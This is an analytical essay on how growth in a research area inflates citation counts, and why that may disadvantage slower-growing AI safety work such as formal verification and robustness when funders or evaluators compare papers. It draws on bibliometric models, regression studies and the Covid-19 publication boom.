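# Citation counts and the assessment of slower-growing AI safety research, such as verification and robustness

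## The research being compared and the use of citation counts

AI safety research is mostly technical work that aims to identify and prevent unintended behaviour in AI systems. Its areas use very different methods. Some researchers prove theorems about neural networks, while others attack the networks, study their internal workings, or train them on human judgements. People who fund this work or hire researchers often have to compare papers across areas, and they can nearly always look up a paper's citation count, which is the number of later publications that list it among their references.

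Suppose a funder is comparing two research groups, and each has submitted its best paper from the spring of 2022. One paper gives a faster way to prove that small changes to a neural network's input cannot change its output. The other improves on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. The verification paper has 60 citations and the RLHF paper has 900.

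The papers themselves may well explain some of that gap, but the number of later papers that could cite them also differed enormously. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts the number of RLHF papers on the preprint server arXiv at 25 in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by a proxy count. It attributes the growth to RLHF no longer being a safety topic and becoming standard practice in machine learning. If so, many of the 900 citations probably come from people who were not working on safety.

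### Four areas of research

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated specification for every input in a defined set. For a neural-network classifier, a common specification is that no input change below a set size alters its answer. Suppose a toy classifier takes two inputs, a and b, computes the score 3a − 2b, and answers "yes" whenever the score is above zero. At a = 0.5 and b = 0.25 the score is 1, so the answer is "yes". If each input may move by at most 0.1 in either direction, the score can fall by at most 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The score therefore stays at or above 0.5, and the answer stays "yes" for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range. Testing a million altered inputs would not guarantee this, because the input that breaks the classifier could be one that nobody tried. Real networks stack many such sums with nonlinear steps in between,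 which makes the bounds loose or slow to compute, and much verification research tries to make them tighter or faster to compute.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working correctly on altered, unusual or hostile inputs. In its brief *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) included both deliberate attacks and accidental failures under this heading. A model might fail accidentally when used in a setting unlike the one it was trained for. One familiar attack is the adversarial example, an input changed, often imperceptibly, to make a model fail. For example, someone can adjust the pixels in a photograph of a school bus by amounts too small to see, causing a classifier to label it an ostrich.

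Verification and robustness overlap. CSET's definition of robustness research also includes tools for showing that a system will work robustly under given assumptions, which fits the toy proof above. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces formal verification of AI to the older practice of verifying software and hardware. A paper that proves a robustness property therefore belongs to both traditions, and its label depends on the categories each study uses.

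Interpretability researchers try to explain the millions or billions of numbers inside a trained model in terms a person can understand. For instance, they might test whether a network that recognises zebras relies on an internal representation of stripes by measuring how much the "zebra" score changes when that representation becomes stronger or weaker.

In reward learning, a model learns its objective instead of receiving a fixed one from its designers. RLHF is the best-known example. People pick the better answer from each pair of chatbot answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

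### What the citation figures measure

A citation count depends on the database, the date of the search, and the citation window, which is the period after publication during which citations are counted. A two-year window for a paper published in January 2022 excludes citations made after the end of 2023. Evaluators who copy today's total from a search page are using a longer window for older papers.

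The effect appears in figures from MATS, a fellowship that pairs about 120 early-career AI safety researchers with mentors in each cohort. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, fellows whose latest cohort was 6.0 averaged 33.0 citations, and those from cohort 9.0 averaged 2.2. The earlier group had had about two years to publish and the later group about six months. According to the analysis, such comparisons mix up the programme's effect with the time available. A careful evaluator would compare papers of the same age, as the imaginary funder did, but this does not correct for differences in how many later papers each area produces.

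A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. Someone whose five papers have 50, 12, 6, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4. The index would still be 4 if the first paper had 5,000 citations, so one highly cited paper has little effect on it. But the index depends on citation counts, so whatever raises the counts of most papers in an area will tend to raise the h-indices of the people who work there.

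Waltman (2015), in *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators*, says that these indicators play a prominent role in research evaluation. In some cases, he used citation counts himself to help decide which publications to include in his review. Citation counts are attractive because anyone can run or repeat a Google Scholar search for free, in seconds, and without understanding the paper, whereas judging a new verification method properly takes a reader who can follow the proof. Citation counts also "seem objective and readily comparable", as RN Law Group writes in *How many citations do you need for an EB-1A?*, a guide for visa applicants.

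### Studies that weigh or select papers by citations

The clearest documented uses of citation counts are in studies that map the field. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares the output of five AI companies with that of six American universities. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classes 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. It measures each institution's impact by total citations, mostly from Google Scholar. An institution with two of a paper's ten authors was credited with a fifth of the paper and a fifth of its citations.

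The companies are far ahead on this measure. Across all generative AI research, their 1,527 papers (after the adjustment for authorship) had 119,845 citations, a mean of 78 per paper, while the universities' 3,578 papers had 78,858, a mean of 22. For safety and reliability research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. When Strauss and colleagues counted papers instead, the companies were less dominant, except for Google DeepMind. The paper's claim that a few firms have a disproportionate influence on the field therefore depends heavily on the choice of measure. Its other main claim, that researchers neglect the risks of AI systems already in use, depends on that choice much less, because it rests largely on how few papers address those risks.

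Some of the citation totals are sensitive to missing data. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to omit one paper, written entirely at OpenAI, with about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three quarters. Another 43 papers have no citation count. The study also uses a regression to estimate a paper's chance of being among the 1% most cited, with terms for its safety category and for whether it came from a company or a university. The regression treats missing values as zeros and has no term for the year of publication, although the oldest papers had had five years to collect citations and the newest only weeks.

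Using these figures to compare research areas raises a more serious problem. The companies' lead in citations comes mainly from two categories, "model alignment" and "testing and evaluation", and Strauss and colleagues report that output in both has accelerated. Some of the lead could therefore be a growth advantage, meaning extra citations that papers receive because their area publishes more papers after they appear. The study was not designed to separate the effect of growth from merit.

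It also cannot show how verification fares, because none of its eight categories covers it. Robustness to minor changes falls under testing and evaluation, and adversarial attacks fall under privacy and security. Strauss and colleagues counted all research published by Anthropic and OpenAI as generative AI research, but they included papers from the other institutions only if the title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". That filter probably excludes much of those institutions' work on verifying image classifiers and controllers.

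Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used citations to select papers rather than to rank institutions. They reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, recorded each one's Google Scholar citation count on 27 January 2024, and used the counts to choose examples for each of eight types of risk and each category of method. This is a milder use than ranking the whole field, since each paper is compared only with others in its category. It gives verification some protection, because about a tenth of the papers offer algorithms with analytical proofs, typically from a verification perspective, and these form a category of method with its own examples. The risk categories offer no such protection, and a reader who learns the field from their most-cited examples will meet the subjects that attracted the most later papers.

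Other authors treat citations as a measure of influence. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) compared papers that introduce safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for large language models with other papers on the safety of these models, and found a mean of 30.6 citations for the benchmark papers and 47.8 for the rest. Citation counts are also used informally. In a comment on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader compared AI companies' citation counts for recent interpretability papers with an outside rating of their safety practices. The commenter called the search behind the counts "dumb" and warned that Anthropic's habit of not publishing on arXiv affects its count.

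### Grants, fellowships, posts and visas

Much less is documented about how citation counts affect funding and hiring decisions. No major AI safety funder appears to publish a citation threshold or a formula that includes citations, and neither do the laboratories and universities that hire safety researchers. Individual reviewers may still use citation counts, since a grant-maker with forty applications to read can look up an applicant's count in a minute and doesn't have to disclose it.

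MATS has published more about its methods than most. It uses citation counts to promote its work but seems to choose people differently. When it advertised its ninth programme, it cited more than 115 papers, more than 5,200 citations and an organisation-wide h-index of 32 as evidence of its success. For the main technical track of its tenth cohort, the composite score that decided which applicants went forward gave 50% of the weight to research skills, 35% to technical execution and 15% to soft skills. Reviews for two earlier cohorts did include a score for "publication record", which was the strongest single predictor of whether a fellow would later publish. The analysis recommends keeping something similar, but does not describe that score as a count of citations.

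MATS relied on expert opinion to choose mentors. Eighty-seven people applied to supervise fellows in the winter of 2024–25. Twelve advisers rated them from 1 to 10, each concentrating on applicants close to their own expertise, and the median applicant received four ratings. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more, and some who averaged between 5 and 7 to keep the research diverse. For neglected research areas, it paid special attention to the advisers who specialised in them. MATS describes no rule about citations in its account of the procedure.

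Citations are used most openly in immigration, though the rules are not specific to AI safety. The EB-1A is an American immigration category for people of "extraordinary ability". According to RN Law Group, neither the law nor the immigration service's policy sets a minimum citation count or h-index for it, and officials weigh an applicant's citations relative to field and career stage. An article in the National Law Review says that 200 citations might be exceptional for a philosopher but an early-career total for a molecular biologist. This approach is sensible, but the result depends on how broadly an official defines the field. If the field is "artificial intelligence", a verification researcher will be compared with people who work on language models.

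In Australia, LegalVision's *National Innovation Visa eligibility*, another law firm's guide, lists a "high h-index for career stage" among the indicators of exceptional achievement that the government considers. The Department of Home Affairs' *Visas for innovation* page mentions only an internationally recognised record of outstanding achievement, without naming a measure. Adjusting for career stage accounts for how long a researcher has had to collect citations, but not for differences between research areas.

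### Three meanings of "bias"

Someone who calls citation counts biased against slower-growing research may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is that citation counts differ between research areas, which anyone with a citation database can check. *Whose fairness?* (2026) examined 692 papers on bias in AI systems, a neighbouring subject, and found that citation counts differed significantly between its domains (Kruskal–Wallis H = 34.55, p ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁷). The Kruskal–Wallis test compares papers' ranks, not their raw counts, so a handful of very highly cited papers could not have produced this result alone. Such a difference is compatible with any explanation, including that some domains produce better work.

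A stronger claim is that the difference does not reflect quality. Supporting it requires a measure of quality independent of citations, such as ratings from experts who read the papers without seeing the counts. The claim could be false even where the gap in counts is large. A fast-growing area may attract more able researchers, or grow because its early papers were unusually good, in which case part of the gap does reflect quality. This possibility is easy to overlook. *Whose fairness?* reports that British papers had a higher median citation count than American ones and takes this to indicate "a stronger per-paper research impact". That may be right, but a difference in medians is not enough to establish it.

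For a verification researcher looking for a grant, the most important claim is that citation counts change decisions. Supporting it would require evidence that a funder or committee consulted the counts and would have chosen differently without them, and hardly any such evidence is public for AI safety. In the MATS mentor selection, it seems that even a large and undeserved gap in citations would have done no direct harm, since the advisers gave ratings and nobody added up citations. Citations could still have affected the ratings indirectly, because advisers tend to know the papers that everyone around them cites, and a researcher whose work they know can more easily get a rating of 7.

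## How growth in a research area raises its citation counts

Every citation a paper receives is a reference in a later paper. If the papers in an area cite only one another, the citations its older papers receive in a year equal the references to them in that year's new papers. This is an accounting identity, so it holds regardless of the papers' quality or people's reasons for citing them. The older papers' average citation count for that year is therefore the number of those references divided by the number of older papers. Growth in the area raises the number of new papers relative to older ones, so there are more references for each older paper.

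### The average in a single year

*Some modifications to the SNIP journal impact indicator* (Waltman, van Eck and colleagues, 2012) gives an example of an area that isn't growing. The area publishes 1,000 papers every year, and each cites 12 papers from the previous three years. That makes 12,000 references spread over 3,000 older papers, so the average older paper receives 4 citations that year.

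A larger research area does not give its papers more citations on average just because more people work in it. With 10,000 papers a year, there would be 120,000 references spread over 30,000 older papers, which is still 4 each. As Althouse, West and colleagues (2008) point out in *Differences in Impact Factor Across Fields and Over Time*, a larger field produces more citations, but they are shared among more papers.

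Now suppose that output multiplies by a factor g every year, so that g is 1.1 at 10% growth. If 1,000 papers appear this year, 1,000/g appeared last year, 1,000/g² the year before, and 1,000/g³ the year before that. The thousands cancel, and the average becomes

12 / (1/g + 1/g² + 1/g³).

At 10% growth, the 12,000 references go to about 2,487 older papers instead of 3,000, an average of 4.8 citations each. At 50% growth, there are only 1,407 older papers, and the average is 8.5. If output doubles every year, there are 875 older papers, and the average is 13.7. That is more than three times the average with no growth, although the quality of the papers and the length of their reference lists haven't changed.

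The average stays at its new level as long as the growth rate stays the same. Althouse and colleagues proved this for the journal impact factor, which is the average number of citations in a given year to a journal's papers from the previous two years. Faster growth gives a higher average, but the average keeps rising only if growth accelerates. At ordinary growth rates the difference is modest. *Comparing journals from different fields of Science and Social Science* (2013) puts the growth term for a two-year window at 0.5 in a field that isn't growing, 0.538 at 5% growth, 0.576 at 10% and 0.654 at 20%. A field growing by 20% a year would have an average about 31% higher than a field with no growth and the same citing habits.

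Waltman and colleagues designed an indicator that should average exactly 1 if output is steady. Across 13,154 journals in the Scopus database, it averaged 1.03. They attributed the excess to growth in the journals' output, which was 3% higher in 2010 than its average over the previous three years.

### Vinkler's model

Garfield (1976) described the basic relationship in *Is the Ratio Between Number of Citations and Publications Cited a True Constant?*, where he tried to explain why the papers cited in a given year received about 1.7 citations each. His formula multiplied the literature's growth rate by the number of references per paper and divided by the share of the literature cited that year. With 7% growth, 12 references per paper and a share of one half, the result is about 1.7. Growth was not his main subject, but he noted that doubling the growth rate would double the ratio.

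*Relationships between the rate of scientific development and citations* (Vinkler, 1996) seems to have been the first paper to build a model around growth. Vinkler defined a paper's "chance for citedness" as the number of references in one year's papers divided by the number of earlier papers available to cite. Multiplying this by the number of years papers stay relevant gives the expected number of citations to an average paper over its lifetime. He assumed that papers cite only their own subfield and that every paper stays relevant for the same period, which he set at two, five or ten years.

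Vinkler then compared imaginary fields in which every paper has 25 references. If a field publishes the same number of papers each year, the average paper collects 25 citations, however long papers stay relevant. If the field grows by 10% a year, the average paper collects 28.8 citations when papers stay relevant for two years, 33.0 for five years and 40.9 for ten. Growth therefore raises citation counts more in fields that keep citing older work. In a field that starts at 100 papers a year and publishes ten fewer each year, the average paper collects 15.6 citations over a five-year lifetime. Vinkler concluded that citation counts are comparable only between fields with similar growth rates and similar numbers of references per paper.

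His argument was theoretical, and the evidence he offered for it was weak. He pointed out that immunology journals had a mean impact factor of 2.55 and mathematics journals 0.37, but he inferred the fields' growth from how recent their references were rather than by counting papers. He also found exceptions in allergy and environmental science, which seemed to be moving very fast but had low impact factors. He tentatively attributed this to their many new journals.

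Althouse and colleagues later measured growth directly and found that, across broad fields in 2004, the growth term alone accounted for only 4.5% of the variation in average impact factor. This is consistent with the identity, because broad fields don't differ much in growth. For nearly all of the 50 largest fields, the growth term lay between 0.47 and 0.59. That range could change an average impact factor by about a quarter, but the averages differed more than elevenfold. Computer science was the one field with a much higher growth term, 0.717, yet it had one of the lower average impact factors because its papers had short reference lists and mostly cited work outside the database. Small research areas can differ far more in growth, so the same formula allows much larger effects for them.

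### One paper over five years

An evaluator usually has one paper and its citation total since publication, so it helps to track the citations that one year's papers receive over time. Suppose that each paper in an area has 20 references, all to papers from the five preceding years. The result depends on how authors divide those references among the years, which they could do in two simple ways. Under *fixed shares*, each of the five years always gets a fifth of the references, or four per citing paper. Under *equal chances*, every paper from the five years is equally likely to be cited, so a year with more papers gets more references.

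Under both assumptions, the average paper in a steady area receives 4 citations a year and 20 in total. The table shows the effect of growth.

| Year after publication | 10% growth, fixed shares | 10% growth, equal chances | 50% growth, fixed shares | 50% growth, equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 20.3 | 11.5 |
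| 5 | 6.4 | 5.3 | 30.4 | 11.5 |
| Total | 26.9 | 26.4 | 79.1 | 57.6 |

The two assumptions differ in how many citations older papers receive. At 50% growth, five-year-old papers make up only 8% of those available to cite. They would receive 8% of the references if every available paper were equally likely to be cited, but they receive 20% if each age has a fixed share. Under fixed shares, their counts climb steeply because they receive that 20% when the area is publishing the most papers.

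At 50% growth, the area's output in the five years after publication is 1.5, 2.25, 3.4, 5.1 and 7.6 times its output in the year of publication. With fixed shares, the total is 20 times the ordinary average of these ratios. With equal chances, it is 20 times their harmonic mean (five divided by the sum of their reciprocals), which large values affect much less. The two means are close when the ratios are similar, as they are at 10% growth, and the gap between them widens as the ratios spread out.

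The evidence somewhat favours fixed shares. Golosovsky and Solomon (2014), in *Uncovering the dynamics of citations of scientific papers*, compared the references in a physics journal's 2010 papers with those in all 1982 papers covered by the Science Citation Index. The lists had grown from 21.5 references to 35, but the cited papers had almost the same mix of ages. Equal chances would also produce a constant mix if the growth rate stayed the same, so a better test is whether the mix differs between fast-growing and slow-growing disciplines. *Uncited papers are not unread* (2020) reports that it varies little between disciplines.

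Some evidence also suggests that papers do not have equal chances of being cited, at least over long periods. *Citation Statistics from 110 Years of Physical Review* divided the number of references to each past year by the number of papers published in that year. With equal chances, this ratio would be the same for every year, but it fell with age as a power law. According to *Science of science* (2022), it is still an open question how far the ageing of references departs from what growth alone would produce. None of this evidence comes from an area growing by 50% a year, so the gap between 57.6 and 79.1 is best read as uncertainty about the size of the effect.

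### Growth after publication

A paper's citation count is raised only by growth in its research area that comes after the paper is published. People often miss this and assume that every paper in a fashionable area benefits equally.

Suppose an area publishes 100 papers a year for a long time, then grows by 50% a year for five years and levels off at about 759 papers a year. Under fixed shares, a paper published in the last year before the growth receives 79.1 citations in its first five years. A paper published three years into the growth receives 42. A paper from the final year of growth receives 20, the same number as in an area that never grew, even though its own area is now more than seven times as large. If the area then shrank by 20% a year instead of levelling off, that last paper would receive 10.8.

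With equal chances, the contrast is smaller. The paper from the last quiet year collects 46.8 citations and the one from the end of the boom collects 26.7. The later paper still has a small advantage because, for its first few years, it competes with older papers from years when the area was smaller.

The advantage can fade even while output is still climbing. In one of Vinkler's imaginary fields, yearly output runs 100, 400, 900, 1,600 and so on, so each year's increase is bigger than the last but smaller in proportion to what came before. With a two-year lifetime, the expected total starts at 90 citations and falls to 62, 50 and 44 as the starting point moves forward a year at a time. (Vinkler's text lists half of these values, apparently because it omits the multiplication by two years that he used in his table.)

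Growth ratios in AI safety can be extreme. By the LessWrong count, RLHF had a ratio of 71 between 2021 and 2025. If the average RLHF paper from 2025 cited one RLHF paper from 2021, the 2021 papers would have averaged 71 citations each in 2025 alone. In an area with constant output, the same citation rate would have given them one each. An RLHF paper from 2025 doesn't have this advantage yet, and whether it gets one depends on how many papers follow it. An evaluator who marked down all RLHF papers by the same factor would therefore be unfair to the newest ones.

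The very first papers in an area can receive even more citations. *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) compared Barabási and Albert's paper introducing scale-free networks, in which a few nodes have a very large share of the connections, with 692 later papers that had the term in their titles. The founding paper had 9.8 times as many citations as the trend among the later papers would predict. Growth alone can't explain such a large gap between the first paper and the next few, which had nearly as much growth ahead of them. The study attributes the gap to papers attracting new citations in proportion to those they already have, though the founding paper may also have been unusually important.

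### What the model leaves out

The identity assumes that no citations enter or leave the area, but in real areas some do. Suppose that in the steady example two of every paper's 12 references go to a second area of the same size, which doesn't cite the first. The average falls from 4 to 3.3 in the citing area and rises to 4.7 in the other. Waltman and colleagues note that citations between fields need not distort comparisons if they flow both ways, but that one-way flows, such as from an applied field to a more basic one, do.

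Openness also means that a verification paper can benefit from the growth of a fast-growing neighbouring area if people there often cite it, even if verification itself isn't growing. For example, the scale-free networks paper has 11,982 citations, and the 692 later papers would account for only 6% of them even if they all cited it. *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (2008) found a strong advantage for the earliest papers in some areas and none in others, and suggests that those other areas may not be self-contained fields.

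Reference lists have been getting longer, which raises citation counts even if the number of papers stays the same. In physics, Golosovsky and Solomon estimated that output grew by about 4.6% a year and reference lists by about 2%. At those rates, growth in output alone would multiply the average paper's yearly citations by about 1.6 ten years after publication, and growth in both would multiply them by about 1.9. Across indexed journals, Althouse and colleagues found that the average list grew from 22 references in 1994 to 32 in 2004, which was more than enough to explain the rise in impact factors over that decade. Growth in output contributed almost nothing to the rise because it had not accelerated. An analyst who compares counts from different years could easily mistake the effect of longer lists for the effect of a growing field.

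New papers also compete with old ones for attention. The examples above only partly allow for this, because they assume that authors look back five years however much there is to read. In an area growing by 50% a year, authors may stop citing older work sooner. If they cited only the last two years' papers, choosing among them with equal chances, and kept to 20 references each, the average paper would collect 36 citations over two years instead of 57.6 over five. That is still well above the 20 it would get in an area of constant size. In a closed area with steady growth and reference lists of constant length, competition can shrink the average advantage but can't remove it, because each year's papers outnumber those of any earlier year.

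The model gives only averages, but a few papers receive most of the citations, and this is its most serious omission for anyone judging a single paper. At 50% growth under fixed shares, 100 papers collect about 7,910 citations. Ninety-nine of them could have 20 each, just as in a steady area, if the remaining one had about 5,930. Golosovsky and Solomon describe a mechanism that favours this kind of concentration. Authors find some papers directly and others in the reference lists of what they have read. In Golosovsky and Solomon's model of physics papers, about 65% of references come from those lists. An author's chance of citing a paper this way rises steeply with the number of papers they have read that cite it. It is about four times as high with two such papers as with one, and about nine times as high with three. The extra references in a growing area could therefore go mostly to papers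 that were already well known. The identity can't be used to tell whether ordinary papers gain as well, though the regression evidence suggests that they do.

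## How large the growth advantage is and whether it reflects quality

Sjögårde and Didegah (2022), in *The association between topic growth and citation impact of research publications*, studied individual papers instead of averages, which they believed nobody had done before. They found that ordinary papers also gain citations from topic growth.

### A study of 4,000 topics

Sjögårde and Didegah took their topics from an algorithm that sorted about 30 million publications in Web of Science into about 118,000 groups according to which papers cite which. Each topic averages roughly 250 papers since 1995, which makes it far narrower than a research area such as robustness. They picked eight disciplines, ranging from chemistry to education, with more than 4,000 topics between them, and counted citations up to March 2021 for articles and reviews published in 2015. They calculated each topic's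 growth ratio by dividing its output in 2016–2018 by its output in 2013–2015. They left out topics with 15 papers or fewer in either period because such small numbers fluctuate too much.

Papers with more authors, longer reference lists or better-known journals tend to have more citations, and such papers might be more common in growing topics. The regressions therefore control for the number of authors, the number of references and the journal's impact factor. Many papers have hardly any citations, which makes the counts hard to model, so Sjögårde and Didegah split the analysis at three citations. One regression estimates the odds that a paper gets more than three. The other covers only the papers that did, and estimates how topic growth shifts the median and other points of their citation distribution.

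Among papers with more than three citations, one extra unit of growth ratio was associated with about 2.5 to 13 more citations at the median, depending on the discipline. The association was positive in all eight disciplines and larger towards the top of the citation distribution. In chemistry, which includes graphene research, it was about 13 citations at the median and about 30 at the ninetieth percentile. For comparison, an extra point of journal impact factor was associated with about three more citations in most disciplines.

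However, a one-unit difference in growth ratio is large. A topic that published 100 papers in each three-year period has a ratio of 1, and a topic that went from 100 papers to 200 has a ratio of 2, so the estimates compare no growth with growth of about 26% a year. The average ratio in the eight disciplines was only between 1.1 and 1.6. For a more ordinary difference, such as between ratios of 1 and 1.2, the estimates give about 0.5 to 2.6 extra citations. RLHF's growth between 2021 and 2025 corresponds to a three-year ratio of about 24. Multiplying the estimates by 23 to compare RLHF with a topic that isn't growing would be guesswork, because very few topics in the study can have grown nearly that fast.

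These effects look smaller than the accounting model would suggest. In a closed area growing by 26% a year, the average paper would get about twice as many citations over five years as in a steady area. In the regression that estimates a gain of 2.5 citations, every paper has more than three, so the gain can't be a doubling. This may be partly because the model describes averages, and the highly cited papers that pull averages up gained the most. Papers also cite a lot of work from outside their topic, and few topics keep growing at the same rate for five years. Splitting the analysis at three citations could also lower the estimate, since growth lifts some weak papers just above three, and they pull down the median of the group they join.

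A one-unit increase in growth ratio multiplied the odds of getting more than three citations by a factor that ranged from 1.68 in political science to 3.0 in psychology. In the discipline closest to AI, which covers computational science and electronics, the factor was 1.86. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A paper with a 50% chance would therefore rise to 63% with the political science factor or 75% with the psychology factor, and a paper with an 80% chance would rise to 87% or 92%. Sjögårde and Didegah describe the psychology result as "three times more likely", which overstates it, since a probability above one third cannot triple.

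### Problems with the estimates

The study leaves out conference papers because their citation counts are sparse and even more skewed than those of articles. This omission matters much more for computing than for psychology, because computing researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences. Many AI safety papers appear only at machine-learning conferences or as preprints, so a sample like this would exclude them. Sjögårde and Didegah warn against generalising their results even to the rest of science, and applying their numbers to AI safety is riskier still.

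Timing is a more basic problem, because the growth ratio depends on output in 2016–2018, when the 2015 papers were already collecting citations. If a 2015 paper introduces a technique so useful that sixty later papers apply it, those papers both cite it and make its topic grow. In the regression, the paper appears to have done well because its topic was growing, although the paper caused the growth. Cases like this could explain much of the effect at the top of the distribution. They explain the median less well, because the typical paper also gained, and few of a topic's papers can have caused its growth.

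The way the topics were built may also inflate the association. The algorithm grouped papers using citations up to 2021, including the ones that the study then counted as outcomes. If a 2017 paper cites a popular 2015 paper, that citation makes the two more likely to be placed in the same topic, and the 2017 paper then adds to the topic's growth. The study is therefore partly using citations to predict citations. Defining topics by the words in titles and abstracts would avoid this. Sjögårde and Didegah acknowledge that researchers know little about how well this kind of clustering captures new topics as they form.

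Controlling for journal impact probably has the opposite effect, making the growth advantage look smaller than it is. If a topic was growing before 2015, that growth had already raised the impact factors of the journals that specialise in it, so the regression attributes to journal impact some citations that were due to growth. Editors of prominent journals may also favour topics that they expect to grow. But the regression doesn't control for authors' reputations or for free access to the paper, and if well-known authors tend to move early into growing topics, the effect of their fame will look like an effect of growth. It's hard to say which of these errors is largest, so the study is much better evidence that a growth advantage exists than of its size.

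### The Covid-19 boom

A better test would use growth that no paper caused, and the growth of Covid-19 research comes close to that. Scientists turned to the topic because of the virus rather than an outstanding earlier paper. *The effect of the rapid growth of covid-19 publications on citation indicators* (Sjögårde, 2022) found 31,789 articles and reviews on Covid-19 from 2020 and 74,064 from 2021.

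About 170 papers from 2019 had more than 200 citations by the end of 2020. Almost 1,000 papers from 2020 had more than 200 by the end of 2021, and nearly all of the increase came from papers on Covid-19.

Growth in output explains only part of this. The Covid-19 papers from 2021 had about 30 references each, and 37% of these were to papers from 2020. In medical journal categories, the share going to the previous year is usually between 5% and 15%. With 2.3 papers from 2021 for every one from 2020, a share of 37% would give the average 2020 paper up to about 26 citations in 2021 alone, if all those references stayed within the Covid-19 literature. A share of 10% would give it only 7. The share was high because the topic was so new that there was little to cite except the previous year's papers. The same is true of any brand-new topic, but not of older areas such as formal verification.

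Covid-19 papers also lowered the citation scores of researchers working on other subjects. Many evaluations use a field-normalised score, which divides a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field, year and type. In the category for general and internal medicine, papers on other subjects averaged about 3.5 citations after two years and Covid-19 papers averaged 55. Although only 8% of the papers were about Covid-19, they raised the category's average to 7.7. A cancer paper with 14 citations would have scored 4 without the Covid-19 papers and about 1.8 with them. Sjögårde also imagines a paediatrics unit whose papers always receive the average number of citations for papers unrelated to Covid-19. Its score would fall from 1 to 0.71 without any change in its work. If language-model papers have raised the average for artificial intelligence in the same way, verification papers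 in that category have received lower scores even where their citation counts held steady.

Journal impact factors went up instead. Sjögårde estimated them from three Web of Science indexes, so his figures differ somewhat from the official ones. The *Lancet*'s rose from about 65 to 169 in a single year. If the imaginary paediatrics unit had published equally in the three largest paediatrics journals, the average impact factor of its journals would have risen by about 54%. The unit would have looked worse on one common indicator and better on another, though neither change had much to do with its research.

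The study did not measure quality, so none of this proves that the early Covid-19 papers were weak, and some were surely very important. A cleaner test of the growth advantage would use coronavirus papers from 2018 and 2019, which were finished before anyone knew that the subject was about to grow rapidly.

### New issues and very large fields

Articles on new issues tend to get extra citations only in some fields. In *Do new research issues attract more citations?*, Thelwall and Sud (2020) identified trending terms in 25 Scopus subject categories by comparing the words in one year's titles, keywords and abstracts with those of the previous four years. They then examined the citations of articles containing each term. Articles on new issues usually had more citations than other articles in some fields, such as organic chemistry, but fewer in others, including history.

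Thelwall and Sud suggest explanations for the negative results that are compatible with a growth advantage. A disease outbreak can produce a burst of articles and then end, and a journal can devote a special issue to a subject that nobody takes up afterwards. In both cases, the growth comes before or at publication, and few later papers exist to cite the work. Sjögårde and Didegah measured growth after publication. Some of the trending terms also reflect changes in writing style, language or national focus, so they are weak evidence of growth in topics.

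In physics, *Prediction of citation dynamics of individual papers* (2019) reports that papers published soon after a fast-growing topic emerged had a good head start. It examines several areas with a well-defined beginning. The author chose them partly from personal experience and might not have thought of areas that appeared and quickly faded.

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, give a reason to doubt that new papers benefit at all once a field is very large. They argue that readers who can't keep up with the number of papers fall back on well-known ones, and that new ideas arrive so fast that they compete for attention and none gets enough to spread through the field. They tested this on 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects.

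In electrical and electronic engineering, for example, the most cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations and the less cited half received 43.7% when the field published about 10,000 papers a year. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7% and the less cited half slightly more than 20%. Across subjects, a new paper was less likely to reach the top 0.1% when more papers came out in the same year. The few that got there in the largest fields typically did so in less than a year, compared with about nine years in fields with 1,000 papers a year. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans also compared the same electrical engineers' citations over time. When the field was ten times as large, a citation by the same author was about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1%, so the shift isn't only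 due to newcomers having different habits.

Chu and Evans studied the size of fields, not their growth rates, so their findings don't directly contradict Sjögårde and Didegah's. But their results do suggest that the additional references in a growing field could go mainly to its classics rather than to new papers.

This is probably a smaller problem within individual areas of AI safety. The effects that Chu and Evans describe are most pronounced in fields with tens of thousands of papers a year, whereas a topic in Sjögårde and Didegah's study has about ten, and even RLHF had fewer than 2,000 in 2025. However, artificial intelligence as a whole is among the ten largest subjects that Chu and Evans plot, so a verification paper that needs attention from the whole AI community has to compete with that community's classic papers.

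He, Sun and Lu (2023), in *Research Explosion*, analysed 60.8 million papers from 1960 to 2015. In 15 of 20 fields, including computer science, papers tended to receive fewer citations in their first five years as more literature accumulated, after the regression controlled for the papers' reference lists. This seems to be the opposite of a growth advantage, but He and colleagues measured the accumulated literature of all science, which is the same for every paper published in a given year. Their result therefore describes change over time and can't show whether papers in fast-growing areas were cited more than those in slow-growing areas in the same year.

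### Whether the extra citations are earned

Even if papers in growing topics receive more citations because of the growth, they might still deserve them. When hundreds of researchers, most of whom know the subject well, drop other projects to follow up a result, they are betting years of their own work that it matters. On this view, growth reflects many informed judgements, and an evaluator who corrects for it throws that information away. The paper that opened the topic deserves particular credit, since much of the later research wouldn't exist without it. Chu and Evans concede that they can't rule out something similar in their own data, namely that a field may grow because it has settled on a fruitful set of classics.

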